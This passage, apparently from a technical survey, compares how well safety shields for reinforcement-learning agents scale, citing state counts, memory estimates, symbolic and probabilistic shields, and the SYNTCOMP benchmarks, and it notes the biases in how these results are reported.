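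Anand and colleagues computed their STARs shield for their largest kitchen model at a rate of about 600 states per second. If the model was stored state by state and filled the machine's 256 gigabytes of memory, each state took about 116 kilobytes. At the same rates, a warehouse model with three people and 200 million positions would need almost four days and 23 terabytes, so the computation would run out of memory long before it ran out of time. A more compact representation could change these estimates considerably.

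Symbolic models are harder to compare by size. The adaptive GR(1) shield for the game Seaquest has 22 Boolean variables, or about 4.2 million assignments, but a tool using decision diagrams does not enumerate them. For the shields by Rodríguez and colleagues, the number of comparisons in the specification matters, not the number of states. Both kinds of shield enforce only safety at run time.

Koenighofer and colleagues write that the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, but this figure is for safety objectives, where one backward pass through the graph is enough. Probabilistic shields often simplify the problem further by considering only a fixed number of future steps, such as the length of a mission. Without that limit, even a very unlikely accident would eventually happen with probability 1, and the shield would have to block almost everything. Goals that must keep recurring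 can't be simplified this way.

Shields with learned models do not fit into the table either. They do most of their computation at each decision instead of before deployment, so they are limited by the time available per decision and the accuracy of the predictions.

SYNTCOMP's LTL benchmarks can be thousands of characters long, but they have no separate environment model. The shield experiments use models with up to millions of states, but only a few requirements. Neither set of results shows how long it takes to synthesize a shield for twenty interacting progress requirements on a graph with a million positions.

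Both sets also reflect the choices of the people who build the tools. Many SYNTCOMP benchmarks come from participants' own research, and the rest come from the literature or from generators, but the competition records every timeout. Shielding researchers choose their own environments and seldom report the size at which synthesis failed. The table's only study of progress is by the developers of the shield it evaluates.
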